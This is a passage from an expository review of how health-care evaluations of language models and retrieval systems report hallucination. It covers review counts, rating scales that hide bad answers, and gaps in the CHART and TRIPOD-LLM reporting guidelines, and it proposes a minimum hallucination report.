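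These figures depend on a narrow definition. The reviewers classified each study by the procedure it described, regardless of what the study called it. A check counted only if it compared the output with the evidence the system had retrieved. Comparing answers with an outside reference didn't count, nor did having experts count hallucinations based on their own knowledge.

In the earlier example, a system repeats a misprinted leaflet's claim that metformin lowers vitamin B6. A study in which doctors marked that answer false would have found a real hallucination, but it would still be among the 116 with no evidence check. A study that compared the answer with the leaflet would be among the 41 that had one, even though it would miss the error. The review therefore measures how often researchers look for faithfulness errors, but it can't show how many looked for factuality errors.

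The definition covers any assessment of support, including ratings and average scores, so the number of studies that published a hallucination rate may not be 41. It could be lower, because some studies may have published only a score, or higher, because some of the 116 may have counted false statements in another way.

The search probably raised the shares somewhat. The reviewers wanted studies that described their evaluation methods, so they included "hallucination", "grounding" and "faithfulness" in their search terms, which made papers that measured these things easier to find. If 15% of all health-care RAG papers checked for support, and the search found 90% of those but only 60% of the rest, the share in the review would be 21%. The real effect may be smaller, because the search also used general terms such as "evaluation" and "metrics", and the reviewers followed citations to find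 papers it had missed. They also excluded papers with no evaluation, which raises the shares further.

The reviewers could code only what they read, so a possible error in the other direction is that they missed checks for support that researchers made but didn't describe. This would affect a count of what researchers do, but not a count of what they report.

### Whole answers, claims and citations

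Only 22 of the 41 studies made detailed checks. Seventeen checked claims or statements and 21 checked citations or sources, so at least 16 did both. The other 19 studies either checked support for whole answers or didn't state what unit they checked.

The reviewers recommend stating the unit of every check, because a check of whole answers can miss a single unsupported claim.

Although 21 studies checked individual citations or sources, only 12 assessed citation correctness, defined as whether sources exist, are accurate and support the text they accompany. Showing a citation beside an answer didn't count. The reviewers don't explain the difference, but some studies probably tested whether a retrieved passage supported an answer without testing the citation the user would see.

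The figure of 12 is the most worrying in the review, because being able to trace an answer to its source is one of the main reasons to use RAG in medicine. A doctor who sees a link to a real paper may reasonably assume that the paper supports the advice, but in more than nine out of ten of these studies, the researchers did not report testing this.

The reviewers found that 45 of the 157 studies (28.7%) formally assessed safety, and they assigned each of these one main approach. The most common, used in 22 studies, was rating safety, harm or clinical risk. Only six studies focused mainly on hallucination, factual error or a mismatch with the evidence, though others may have included hallucination as a secondary measure.

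Few studies reported enough for readers to judge the quality of the checks. People evaluated the output in 94 studies, but only 26 of these (27.7%) reported how well the raters agreed. Another 41 studies (not necessarily the 41 that checked for support) used an LLM judge, and only 15 of them described any measure to control the judge's bias. As the previous section showed, a hallucination rate from a single unchecked rater or judge can be far from the true rate.

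Most of the tests also took place away from patients and clinics. In 140 of the 157 studies, researchers evaluated the system only offline, for example on a set of stored questions. Seventeen studies included a pilot or user study in a realistic workflow, two were prospective clinical studies, and three evaluated a system in use. These categories overlap. Researchers rarely checked evidence in detail in any of the settings closer to practice, where users' questions are less tidy than those in a test set.

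A smaller review, *Overview of RAG-based and LLM-based approaches to personalization in healthcare AI applications* (Althobaiti and Jun, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about systems that adapt their answers to individual patients. It found that relatively few of its 20 selected studies directly evaluated hallucination. The review included only studies that reported their methods and results in detail, so poor reporting in general is unlikely to explain the gap. It also listed hallucination rate as an example of a suitable measure. However, it doesn't state how many studies "relatively few" refers to, so the finding adds little precision.

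### Hallucination inside accuracy scores

Reviews of human ratings show more clearly how studies can include hallucination in a broader category without reporting it separately. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) examined 71 studies in which people rated the reliability of a model's answers. It classed 26 as clinical and 45 as public health, a group that included patient education. All but one of the 71 studies tested a version of ChatGPT.

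Yang and colleagues recorded the name of every quality the studies rated and counted how often each name appeared. They then merged the rarer names into more common ones with similar meanings. This produced six core indicators: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. They put names that were too broad, or too specific to one study, into an "other" group and left it out of the analysis.

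Hallucination isn't one of the six categories, but some of the 71 studies may still have rated it. Yang and colleagues could have put a hallucination score under accuracy, safety or "other", depending on its definition. They classed "usefulness", for example, as relevance in some studies and as completeness or clarity in others. They list the original names in an appendix.

Their more detailed counts weaken the claim that researchers neglect false answers altogether. Adding the clinical and public-health groups together gives these totals:

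| What the raters assessed | Studies | Share of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 45 | 63% |
| Agreement with guidelines, literature or policy | 12 | 17% |
| Potential for harm | 12 | 17% |
| Validity of evidence or sources | 10 | 14% |

Most of the 71 studies looked for factual errors in some form. Far fewer assessed the evidence or sources behind an answer. Five didn't define the qualities they rated, so a reader can't tell what their scores covered.

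The 71 studies may understate how often researchers in health care measure hallucination, because Yang and colleagues excluded 105 reports focused on choosing or optimising a model and 33 focused on technical development. Engineers who build a chatbot may be more likely to measure hallucination than clinicians who test a finished one.

A study can check answers for errors without reporting how many it found. At least 24 of the 71 studies used a five-point scale, on which very different results can produce the same average. Suppose raters score 100 answers from each of two systems. The first system gets a 5 for 80 answers and a 1 for the other 20, which contain dangerous fabrications. The second gets a 5 for 20 answers and a 4 for the other 80, which are slightly imprecise. Both systems average 4.2, so readers can't distinguish them if the paper publishes only the average.

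Definitions of accuracy can also combine false statements with missing ones. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies and sorted what those studies evaluated into 17 dimensions, with correctness, error and omission grouped under accuracy. An answer that leaves out a warning about kidney disease and one that invents a drug interaction could both lose marks for accuracy, but only the second contains a hallucination. A developer needs to know which fault occurred, because a longer answer might repair an omission but introduce more false claims.

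Other classifications split hallucination between categories. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* uses seven dimensions from Bedi and colleagues' framework for testing language models in health care, and adds readability and usability as an eighth. "Accuracy" means agreement with a reference answer, while "factuality" means agreement with the perceived consensus and the correctness of any cited sources.

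Under this scheme, a wrong dose could count against accuracy if the test has an answer key, or against factuality if experts judge it by consensus. An invented reference would count against factuality. Calibration is a separate dimension. The scheme separates several things that a single accuracy score would mix, but has no category for false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Reviewers who follow it can therefore count evaluations of factuality without knowing how many reported a hallucination rate.

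### Two of eleven Alzheimer's studies

A review by Adiniaev and colleagues did count the studies that measured hallucination itself. It covered 11 studies of language models in the care of people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes it, and two gave a number for hallucinations. One was the study described earlier that found no fabricated answers to 60 questions from caregivers.

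In the other, researchers had GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 extract cognitive test scores from clinical notes, which isn't question answering in the usual sense. They counted 3 hallucinations from GPT-4 and 27 from LLaMA-2. The reference answers were GPT-4's own output after human correction, which may have favoured GPT-4. The researchers acknowledged this bias.

A report on question answering should also include only the eight of the 11 studies that evaluated advice or educational material. Only one of these, the caregiver study, counted fabrications. The other three studies concerned diagnosis. One was the study on clinical notes, and the other two tested models that sorted brain scans into categories. Such a model can choose the wrong category, but it doesn't write an explanation in which it could invent a fact.

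Adiniaev and colleagues consider this lack of measurement their most important finding, but they overstate it when they write that the remaining nine studies did not systematically assess whether outputs contained factual errors. According to their own summary, some of the nine rated accuracy. In a 2025 study by Xiao and colleagues, for example, health professionals and care partners rated advice on mild cognitive impairment, and ChatGPT-4o's English answers about treatment averaged 4.67 out of 5 for accuracy. That study captured factual errors only as part of a rating, which is a weaker form of reporting but still a form of checking.

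Eleven studies are also too few to estimate the reporting rate precisely. If they were a random sample of a larger literature, the 95% confidence interval around 2 of 11 would run from about 2% to 52%. The review is useful as a close look at a small field, but it can't establish how often papers in general report hallucination.

### Chatbot advice without a reference

A much larger review, *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), doesn't count how many studies reported on hallucination, but it shows how hard it would be to work out a rate from many published papers. It analysed 137 studies found in a search on 27 October 2023 and recorded how each one chose its model, wrote its questions and judged the answers. Its list of items to extract didn't include whether the study measured hallucination.

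In 89 of the 137 studies (65.0%), the investigators judged answers without referring to a source. Only 21 (15.3%) defined good performance by evidence summaries and recommendations, such as clinical guidelines. An expert can recognise many errors from memory but may miss a plausible invented claim outside their narrow field. Readers also can't check the expert's judgement if the paper doesn't name the standard used.

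Publishing the answers would let others count the hallucinations later. Huo and colleagues found that 65 of 137 studies (47.4%) provided full transcripts of the chatbot's responses. Readers of the other studies have at most a selection, so they can't calculate a hallucination rate. Repeating the test is seldom a substitute, because only one study fully described the version of the model, though another 59 stated whether they had used ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

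The review also recorded that 44 studies (32.1%) addressed the implications for patient safety. A paper could meet this criterion by stating that false advice could harm patients, without measuring or reporting how much of the advice was false.

### Warnings without measurements

None of these reviews counts how many evaluations mention hallucination only as a risk. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* includes six primary studies of chatbots, all of which discuss problems such as inconsistent answers, low transparency and hallucinations in their discussion sections. A study that warns of hallucination there may also measure it elsewhere in the paper, so reviewers would have to check the results and discussion of each study separately to count those that only give a warning.

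The literature on hallucination may also contain more discussion than measurement. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, searched four databases for work published up to July 2026 and included 21 sources. Five were empirical studies or model evaluations, and 16 were reviews, conceptual papers or opinion pieces.

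These proportions don't describe the whole field. Heydari and Alavi included opinion pieces by design, so the 16 aren't failed evaluations. Their search also must have found only a fraction of the relevant experiments, since the RAG review alone found 41 studies that checked whether evidence supported an output. The small number of empirical sources probably reflects how they searched and selected papers as much as how often researchers measure hallucination.

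### What papers about hallucination measure

Outside medicine, Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on text with "hallucination" in the title. The papers appeared between 2021 and 2025 at five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The audit shows how much the meaning of a reported hallucination rate can vary. It can't show how often other evaluations omit hallucination, because it covered only papers on that subject.

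| How the paper defines hallucination | Share of 91 papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error, however confident | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 35% |
| Output that is unfaithful to a supplied text | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4% |

Two papers can both report a hallucination rate of 10% but measure different things. For example, one may count hedged wrong answers while the other leaves them out.

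They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Twenty-three thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported doing so in their own work. The survey is small, but it suggests that disagreement alone doesn't explain why the distinction is missing.

The audit's categories are open to question. Kim and colleagues place HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, among papers that define hallucination as any factual error, even though HalluLens explicitly separates hallucination from factuality, as described earlier. One doubtful case among 91 barely changes the percentages, but it shows how hard it is to assign a paper's definition to a single category.

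Kim and colleagues also report that 23% of the papers in their audit treat hallucination detection as distinct from estimating uncertainty. This figure needs similar care because another reasonable counting rule could raise or lower it. They count papers that acknowledge the difference without applying it. They also exclude every paper that defines hallucination as unfaithful or inconsistent output, even though at least three such papers on their list recognise the difference.

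The share of papers that explicitly define hallucination may also be falling. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues as showing a steady decline since 2021. Without a definition, a hallucination rate is hard to compare with any other, even when the paper states the unit and denominator.

### Why the counts can't be combined

The main counts answer different questions about different groups of papers:

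| Papers reviewed | Period covered | What the reviewers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-care RAG studies | January 2024 to May 2026 | Checks against retrieved evidence | 41 of 157 (26%) |
| Human ratings of reliability in health care | 2023 to July 2025 | Ratings of factual correctness | 45 of 71 (63%) |
| Language models in Alzheimer's care | January 2023 to April 2026 | Hallucination counts | 2 of 11 (18%) |
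| Chatbot health advice | Up to October 2023 | Nothing specific to hallucination | No figure |
| Text-based papers on hallucination | 2021 to 2025 | Definitions based on confidence or plausibility | 35% of 91 |

The sum of the first and third rows, 43 of 168 (26%), has no clear meaning as a reporting rate because the rows use different criteria. A study that measured an average faithfulness score would count in the first row but might not count in the third, while one that tallied false statements experts identified from their own knowledge would count in the third but not the first.

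Combining reviews would also count some studies more than once. The reviews by Huo et al. and Tam et al., for instance, both include a 2023 study by Ayers et al. that compared answers to patients' questions from an online forum. The overlap is probably greatest among early tests of ChatGPT, which many reviews cover.

The 26% and 63% figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that ratings of factual correctness are fairly common where people judge health answers, while checks against the retrieved source are uncommon even in studies of retrieval systems. Health-care evaluations often look for errors, but many don't test faithfulness or publish a separate hallucination rate. The evidence therefore supports this narrower criticism rather than a claim of general neglect.

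### Signs of change in 2026

There is no good evidence yet that the reporting of hallucination is improving. To show a trend, reviewers would have to apply the same definition to comparable papers from each year, and none of the published totals comes from such a comparison. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* combines studies from 2024 to May 2026 in a single total. Yang and colleagues reviewed human evaluations up to July 2025, and Huo and colleagues reviewed chatbot studies up to 2023.

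The later review's 41 evidence checks and the absence of a hallucination item in Huo and colleagues' review don't show that researchers had begun to measure the problem. The earlier review didn't look for such measurements, so the studies it covered may have included some.

Growth in the number of papers can create a similar impression. If 10 of 50 evaluations reported a hallucination rate one year and 40 of 200 did the next, the number reporting one would have quadrupled, but the share would still be 20%.

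Recent studies differ in whether they report hallucination. Two from October 2026 each tested six models on patients' questions and followed CHART, a reporting guideline for studies of chatbot health advice. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* compared English- and Chinese-oriented models on questions about a disease in which bone tissue in the hip dies. It measured hallucination prevalence as one of six outcomes, separate from clinical accuracy and safety risk.

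The other study, *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, was about kidney disease caused by diabetes. Its main outcome was the safety of the information, and its secondary outcomes included accuracy, empathy, readability and several scores for information quality. Hallucination wasn't listed as an outcome. False statements could have lowered an answer's safety or accuracy score, but those scores alone wouldn't show how many answers contained them.

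Two studies can't establish a trend, but they show that separate reporting is feasible with current models and hasn't become universal. The RAG reviewers have published their coding for each of the 157 studies, which would allow a first comparison by year. That comparison would include only the early months of 2026 and would cover only checks against retrieved evidence.

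## Why studies leave hallucination out, and what reporting guidelines ask

Researchers sometimes examine a chatbot's answers in detail but publish no hallucination rate. Lu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reliability-Readability Gap in the Education of Patients*, compared six chatbots' answers about age-related macular degeneration. They took 30 prompts from Google search data and from Chinese and American clinical guidelines, and entered each prompt once into ChatGPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Max in October and November 2025. Two senior ophthalmologists then scored the 180 responses on four scales, without knowing which model had written each one.

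| Scale | What the raters score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| DISCERN | 16 items on the reliability of the information and its coverage of treatment choices | 16 to 80 |
| EQIP (Ensuring Quality Information for Patients) | 20 yes-or-no items on sources, accuracy, clarity and presentation | 0 to 100 |
| Global Quality Scale | One overall rating | 1 to 5 |
| JAMA benchmark | Whether the text shows its authors, sources, conflicts of interest and date | 0 to 4 |

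Lu and colleagues also defined hallucination, and their definition covers invented clinical facts, recommendations that conflict with guidelines, unsupported certainty about diagnosis or treatment, and unverifiable references presented as evidence. But they had not planned to measure it as an outcome, so the ophthalmologists didn't check individual claims, label responses as hallucinated or count how often each model hallucinated. An invented treatment could have lowered a response's scores, but the scores don't show whether any response contained one.

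The paper acknowledges this and warns readers not to treat its results as an estimate of hallucination risk. But it also suggests Grok 4 as a starting point for clinicians who prioritise reliability, because that model scored highest on DISCERN (46.4, in the "fair" range) and EQIP (74.3). A model that occasionally invents information could earn the same scores if its answers were thorough and well organised.

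Lu and colleagues don't explain why they left hallucination out of their plan, and there seems to be no survey of other researchers about the same decision. Published papers document several features of study design that make a hallucination rate hard to produce, but the claim that these features led researchers to leave the rate out is mostly inference.

### Tests and scales made for other purposes

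In a multiple-choice exam, the model picks from answers that somebody else wrote. It can pick a wrong answer but can't invent a drug, a trial or a reference, so graders only have to check the chosen letter. If the model also explains its choice, the explanation can contain inventions, but they don't affect the score. The format clearly limits what a study can find. Researchers may also skip hallucination because of it. This is an inference, but a plausible one, since exam scores are easy to produce and prominent leaderboards rank models by accuracy.

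The mismatch between quality scales and chatbots is better documented. Lu and colleagues note that the JAMA criteria (1997) were meant for online health information. DISCERN (1999) and EQIP (2004) were meant for written patient information. On a web page, a named author and a declared sponsor help readers judge whether to trust the text. A chatbot's answer normally has neither, so a low score is little guide to whether the answer is true. *Evaluating the quality of ChatGPT-generated medical information on major ophthalmic conditions* used EQIP and faulted ChatGPT for not identifying who produced and funded its information.

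High scores can also mislead, because the JAMA criteria measure whether sources are visible, and a response could gain that point by listing references that don't exist. Qwen3-Max averaged 1.90 out of 4 on the JAMA benchmark, almost as high as Grok 4's 1.97, but had the lowest average on the Global Quality Scale, 2.03 out of 5. At least some of Qwen3-Max's responses displayed web citations by default. Lu and colleagues say this may have affected the JAMA scores, which they treat as a measure of visible transparency rather than accuracy.

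Even a scale that covers accuracy can give it little weight. Each EQIP item is worth 5 points out of 100, so a response that fails only one item because of a fabricated fact loses 5 points. By comparison, the best and worst models in the macular degeneration study differed by about 25 points. Researchers probably choose these scales because editors know them and because they allow comparison with older studies of leaflets and websites. These are good reasons to include such a scale, but they don't justify using it as the only measure.

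### How an average hides bad answers

Suppose raters give 18 of 20 answers a 5 and the other two a 1, because those two recommend a treatment that doesn't exist. The mean is

(18 × 5 + 2 × 1)/20 = 4.6.

A set of answers with no bad ones could have the same mean, as the earlier example of two systems showed. The median of 5 is unaffected by the two bad answers. The standard deviation of 1.2 shows that the ratings vary, but a reader can't use it to work out how many patients would have received dangerous advice. Reporting that "two of 20 answers recommended a non-existent treatment" would give the reader that number directly.

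A mean faithfulness score doesn't show how many answers received low ratings. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* reports a mean of 4.6 for its best system, with a standard deviation of 0.84. If the ratings were whole numbers from 1 to 5, these figures could mean that almost no answers received a 1 or a 2, or that up to about 8% did, and a hospital would want to know which is true.

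Medians can hide even more. In the ChatGPT study that used EQIP, the median score for agreement with guidelines was 4, and the middle half of the scores were all 4, but only 21 of the 25 answers (84%) matched the guidelines. The study published both results, but readers can't tell how many of the other four answers contained a false statement, because an answer can also depart from a guideline by leaving something out.

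Averaging hides bad answers because a few low scores barely lower the mean when most scores are high. It may also discourage researchers from counting bad answers, though this is less certain. A team that sees a mean of 4.6 may conclude that there is no problem to investigate.

### Cost, definitions and trust in retrieval

Checking responses claim by claim takes a lot of expert time. Lu and colleagues come closest to documenting this time as a constraint, since they chose 30 prompts partly to keep blinded scoring by ophthalmologists feasible. If each of their 180 responses had contained 20 claims, each rater would have had 3,600 claims to check, which would take 120 hours at two minutes per claim.

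But the extra work doesn't explain why there was no hallucination count at all. The four scales have 41 items in total, so each ophthalmologist recorded 7,380 item scores. A yes-or-no hallucination label for each response would have added 180, or about 2%. Those labels would have taken longer than ordinary scale items because the raters would have had to look things up, but the task was feasible. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* reported such a count for heart failure. Four chatbots each answered 108 questions, and reviewers compared all 432 responses with clinical guidelines and other evidence, then counted the responses with at least one hallucinated statement.

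Researchers who want to count hallucinations must also choose among conflicting definitions. The heart failure reviewers counted only clinically meaningful statements. If the main guideline didn't cover a statement, they looked for support in other guidelines and peer-reviewed research. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, one of the October 2026 studies described earlier, instead counted any factual assertion that its reference sources contradicted or did not support. A true statement on a subject those sources didn't cover would count as a hallucination in that study, but not in the heart failure study.

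*Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* used another rule for judging hallucinations. Its model played a patient from a written case, and investigators asked it questions. Raters accepted details the model made up if they were medically reasonable, and treated only unreasonable ones as problematic hallucinations. This rule is sensible for a simulated patient but would be unacceptable for a chatbot that reads real records.

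Outcome measures vary just as much in studies that don't assess hallucination. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* reviewed 31 studies and found that they used their own non-standard scales for usefulness, appropriateness or quality. These well-documented differences can't fully explain why studies omit hallucination, because Lu and colleagues had a workable definition and still didn't apply it to the responses.

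Some researchers may also leave hallucination out because they assume retrieval has solved it. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* explains that health-care researchers increasingly adopt RAG to reduce factual errors. Its audit found that most studies of these systems don't check whether the retrieved evidence supports the output, but it can't show whether the researchers made that assumption.

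If they did assume so, they were too optimistic. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared the same models with and without access to a German guideline on oral and maxillofacial surgery. According to an automated judge, retrieval reduced hallucinated content from 42% to 4%, and from 40% to 4% on 20 questions about a second guideline. But the remaining hallucinations may be harder for users to notice, because the system is usually right and can cite a guideline.

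### When accuracy is enough

The best defence of omitting a hallucination rate is that accuracy already counts wrong answers. Raters would have to judge hallucination separately and would sometimes disagree, and the resulting rate may be too imprecise to compare models. The macular degeneration study had only 30 responses per model. If one model had hallucinated in 3 responses and another in 6, the 95% confidence intervals would have been about 2–27% and 8–39%, so ranking the six models by such rates would mostly have reflected chance.

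This defence holds for short questions if the system never abstains or hedges and the graders mark every statement in each answer. A second round of marking could then only add errors.

The hallucination rate can't be worked out from accuracy alone if a system can abstain. The main outcome of the simulated-patient study was the share of medically appropriate answers, which the paper describes as the converse of problematic hallucinations and inappropriate refusals. If 10 of 100 answers were inappropriate, a teacher would be much less worried by 10 refusals than by 10 invented symptoms, because a student can see a refusal and ask something else. The raters recorded refusals and inventions in different categories, so reporting them separately would have taken no extra marking.

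The defence also fails when graders mark only the main point of a longer answer. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a chatbot that advises staff on preventing accidents. When asked how to avoid overlooking a patient's pacemaker, it suggested standard intake forms, checklists, alerts in the electronic record, better communication and staff training. The reviewers considered this advice plausible, but the chatbot had attached wrong or overly specific section numbers from a radiotherapy safety guideline. All seven of its test answers contained hallucinations, most often in references to guidelines or in details of accidents given as examples, so a grader who looked only at the main advice could have passed most of them.

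Accuracy and hallucination can also change by very different amounts. In the German guideline study, retrieval raised accuracy ratings by an average of 0.64 points, and the gain was small or non-significant for models that were already strong. Hallucinated content fell by about nine-tenths, which readers would not have learned from the accuracy ratings alone.

Noise is a weak reason to leave out hallucination rates. With 30 short questions, an accuracy of 90% is exactly as imprecise as an error rate of 10%, yet nobody suggests leaving accuracy out. Researchers can address the small sample by asking more questions, or at least by reporting a confidence interval. Disagreement between raters about what counts as a hallucination is a more serious difficulty, which researchers can address by defining the term clearly and measuring how well the raters agree.

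### What CHART asks

A reporting guideline could prompt researchers to plan this before they collect answers. The most relevant one for chatbots is CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, which Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) published in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. It has 12 items and 39 subitems and applies to studies that question a chatbot about health and evaluate its responses. It doesn't cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time.

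Five of the subitems bear directly on errors:

- **7a:** define the reference standard for a successful answer.
- **9ai:** report the measures used to evaluate performance.
- **10a:** report how well the responses agreed with the reference standard.
- **10b:** for responses that departed from it, state the nature of the differences.
- **10c:** report the evaluation for potentially harmful, biased or misleading responses.

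None of the 39 subitems names hallucination, invented content or false citations. Under 10b, a companion paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), recommends that authors at least summarise how often responses deviated from the standard, in what way and by how much. Its discussion of 10b mentions hallucination once, as one type of deviation. Under 10c, "misleading" can include inaccurate or outdated information and advice that evidence doesn't support. The paper recommends giving numbers where possible, such as the percentage of responses flagged.

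A researcher who follows the companion paper closely will therefore publish something close to a hallucination rate. But the paper lets researchers choose their measures. It endorses no system for grading harm, though it gives the World Health Organization's five levels, from no harm to death, as an example. On citations, it suggests only that researchers might report whether the chatbot presented evidence for its advice. It doesn't recommend checking that the evidence exists or supports the advice.

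The companion paper's example shows how easily a report can miss problems. In an invented study of appendicitis advice, a chatbot answers 58 of 60 cases correctly. In the sample text for 10b, both wrong answers advised against surgery, and two surgeons thought one of them could have caused considerable harm. Yet the sample text for 10c states that the researchers detected no responses that might lead to physical harm.

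That imaginary study has one good rule, which is to count any response that contains incorrect information as incorrect, even if it also gives the right recommendation. But the study also counts a failure to give a clinical decision as incorrect, so its accuracy score alone would not separate hallucinations from abstentions.

The way CHART was developed may explain why it has no separate item for hallucination. The developers drew 120 candidate items from the review of 137 chatbot studies described earlier, which recorded the studies' methods and what they reported. A list based on existing practice tends to miss what existing studies neglect. This can only be part of the explanation, because the 531 people who completed the later rounds of voting could suggest additions.

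Authors can also complete the CHART checklist without checking the answers for deviations from a source. *CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a published example from a study of 450 chatbot responses, marks items 7a and 10b as not applicable because the study had no reference standard. That is an honest way to complete the checklist, which guides reporting and doesn't test a study's quality.

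### What TRIPOD-LLM asks

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of medical research, from building a model to testing it in a hospital. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain tasks. Under item 7a, studies of long-form question answering should include measures of output quality, such as consistency, relevance, accuracy and the "presence/type of errors compared to gold standards". Under item 7d, studies that use subjective judgements should report the raters' qualifications, their instructions and how well they agreed.

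The introduction describes hallucination as a known danger that automated scores may miss, and the glossary defines it as text unrelated or only loosely related to the input. No item mentions it, and none specifically concerns citations or harmful output.

The guideline counts multiple-choice questions as classification, so item 7a doesn't apply to them. This is reasonable when the model only picks a letter, but it also exempts studies in which the model explains its answer, unless the authors treat the explanation as a separate task.

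Some authors may never see the request to report errors. In the fillable form of *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, as completed for a 2026 paper, item 7a reads "consistency, relevance, and accuracy, compared to gold standards" and omits the presence and type of errors. An author working from that form could report an accuracy score and consider the item complete.

| Subject | CHART | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
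| Errors | Nature of departures from the reference standard | Presence or type of errors, for long-form answers |
| Fabricated content | No item | No item |
| Whether citations are real and relevant | No item | No item |
| Harm | Evaluation for harmful, biased or misleading responses | No item |
| Agreement between raters | No item | Required for subjective judgements |
| Model version and date of use | Both | Version for all studies; date for evaluations of closed models |

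Following both guidelines would cover more than following either alone, but authors could still omit a hallucination rate and any check of citations.

### Other checklists and adherence

The *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* comes closer to addressing hallucination. It calls for error analysis or other methods to show a low risk of "catastrophic and especially undetected failure". Hallucination can cause undetected failure because users may not notice a falsehood stated confidently. But the wording encourages authors to show that a system is safe, when readers also need to know how often it fails.

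Two more guidelines appeared in early 2026. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) is an international consensus guideline for medical research in general. Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) wrote *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* for studies of medical summaries, arguing that TRIPOD-LLM and other guidelines don't adequately address summarization. They cite hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% in earlier work on summaries, and a review in which only 3% of studies assessed patient safety.

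Early measurements show that many studies omit details the guidelines ask for. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 radiology studies published between the end of November 2022 and the end of 2024, using selected items from TRIPOD-LLM and from MI-CLEAR-LLM, a shorter checklist for studies of accuracy in health care. Every study named its model, but only 68 (27.6%) gave the exact version and 88 (35.8%) the date of use.

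Suh and colleagues also compared studies from before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online. The share that gave the model version rose only slightly, from 26.6% to 28.7%, and the share that provided full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. The comparison came too early to judge the guideline, because the later group covers only five months and many of its authors must have finished their experiments before TRIPOD-LLM existed. The audit didn't look at whether studies reported hallucinations or other types of error, so it can't show how authors respond to item 7a.

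Reviews in other specialties found similar problems. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* found that only one of eight studies referred to a reporting guideline for language models (TRIPOD-LLM). *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found substantial gaps in their descriptions of data, models and prompts.

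There appears to be no published audit of adherence to CHART. The two October 2026 studies described earlier both used CHART, but only one measured hallucination.

### A minimum report

The missing information would fit in a short paragraph or table. Suppose doctors had checked every statement in every answer in the earlier example of 200 questions about metformin. The severity and agreement figures are also invented.

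| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | A false or unsupported statement presented as fact, including a false citation; hedged errors counted separately |
| Unit and denominator | 30 of 200 questions (15%) received an answer with at least one hallucination, or 30 of 190 answers given (15.8%) |
| Abstentions | 10 of 200 questions (5%) |
| Reference standard | A named national guideline and its date, then peer-reviewed research for anything it doesn't cover |
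| Checkers and agreement | Two doctors, working independently without knowing the model; kappa of 0.78 for the hallucination label |
| Severity | 4 answers could have caused serious harm, 11 minor harm and 15 none |
| Confidence interval | 10% to 21% of questions, at 95% confidence |
| Model version and date | Exact model name and version, date of each query, and whether web search was on |

Studies need clear rules for classifying abstentions because replies don't always fit one category. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* sorted answers about cancer into five groups: no response, no response but some additional information, unclear, hallucinated, and no issues. Replies in which the chatbot declined to answer and advised the user to see a doctor went into the second group. If a system never abstains, one sentence is enough to report it. *Benchmarking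 public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions*, for example, reports 0 refusals in 100 responses.

Studies should measure how well raters agree on the hallucination label itself. Lu and colleagues reported high kappas for their four scales, from 0.72 to 0.97, but two doctors can agree that an answer looks well organised and disagree about whether it contains invented information. The highest kappa was for the JAMA criteria, for which raters mainly check whether certain features are present.

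Severity matters because a plain rate counts every hallucination equally. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do different things. They tested five models on 100 orthodontic items, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist, and sorted the responses into clinical, operational and epistemic levels of severity. The osteonecrosis study used a safety scale from 0 to 3 and reported minor omissions separately from unsafe responses. Either approach works if researchers fix the levels before they see the answers and report the count at each level instead of an average.

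The version and date help readers judge whether a result still applies, since companies often update their chatbots without changing the name. Readers need the search settings for the same reason. Lu and colleagues found source links or web citations in some responses from ChatGPT and Qwen3-Max, although nobody had switched search on. They recommend that future studies test models with and without browsing, and record whether the chatbot displayed retrieved sources for each response.

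## Hallucination in scientific question answering

Researchers ask language models what past studies have found, and use them to find papers and to extract details such as sample sizes from papers they already have. Some use a general chatbot, with or without web search. Others use literature assistants such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind, which search indexes of scholarly papers, or "deep research" tools, which run many web searches and write a long report with citations.

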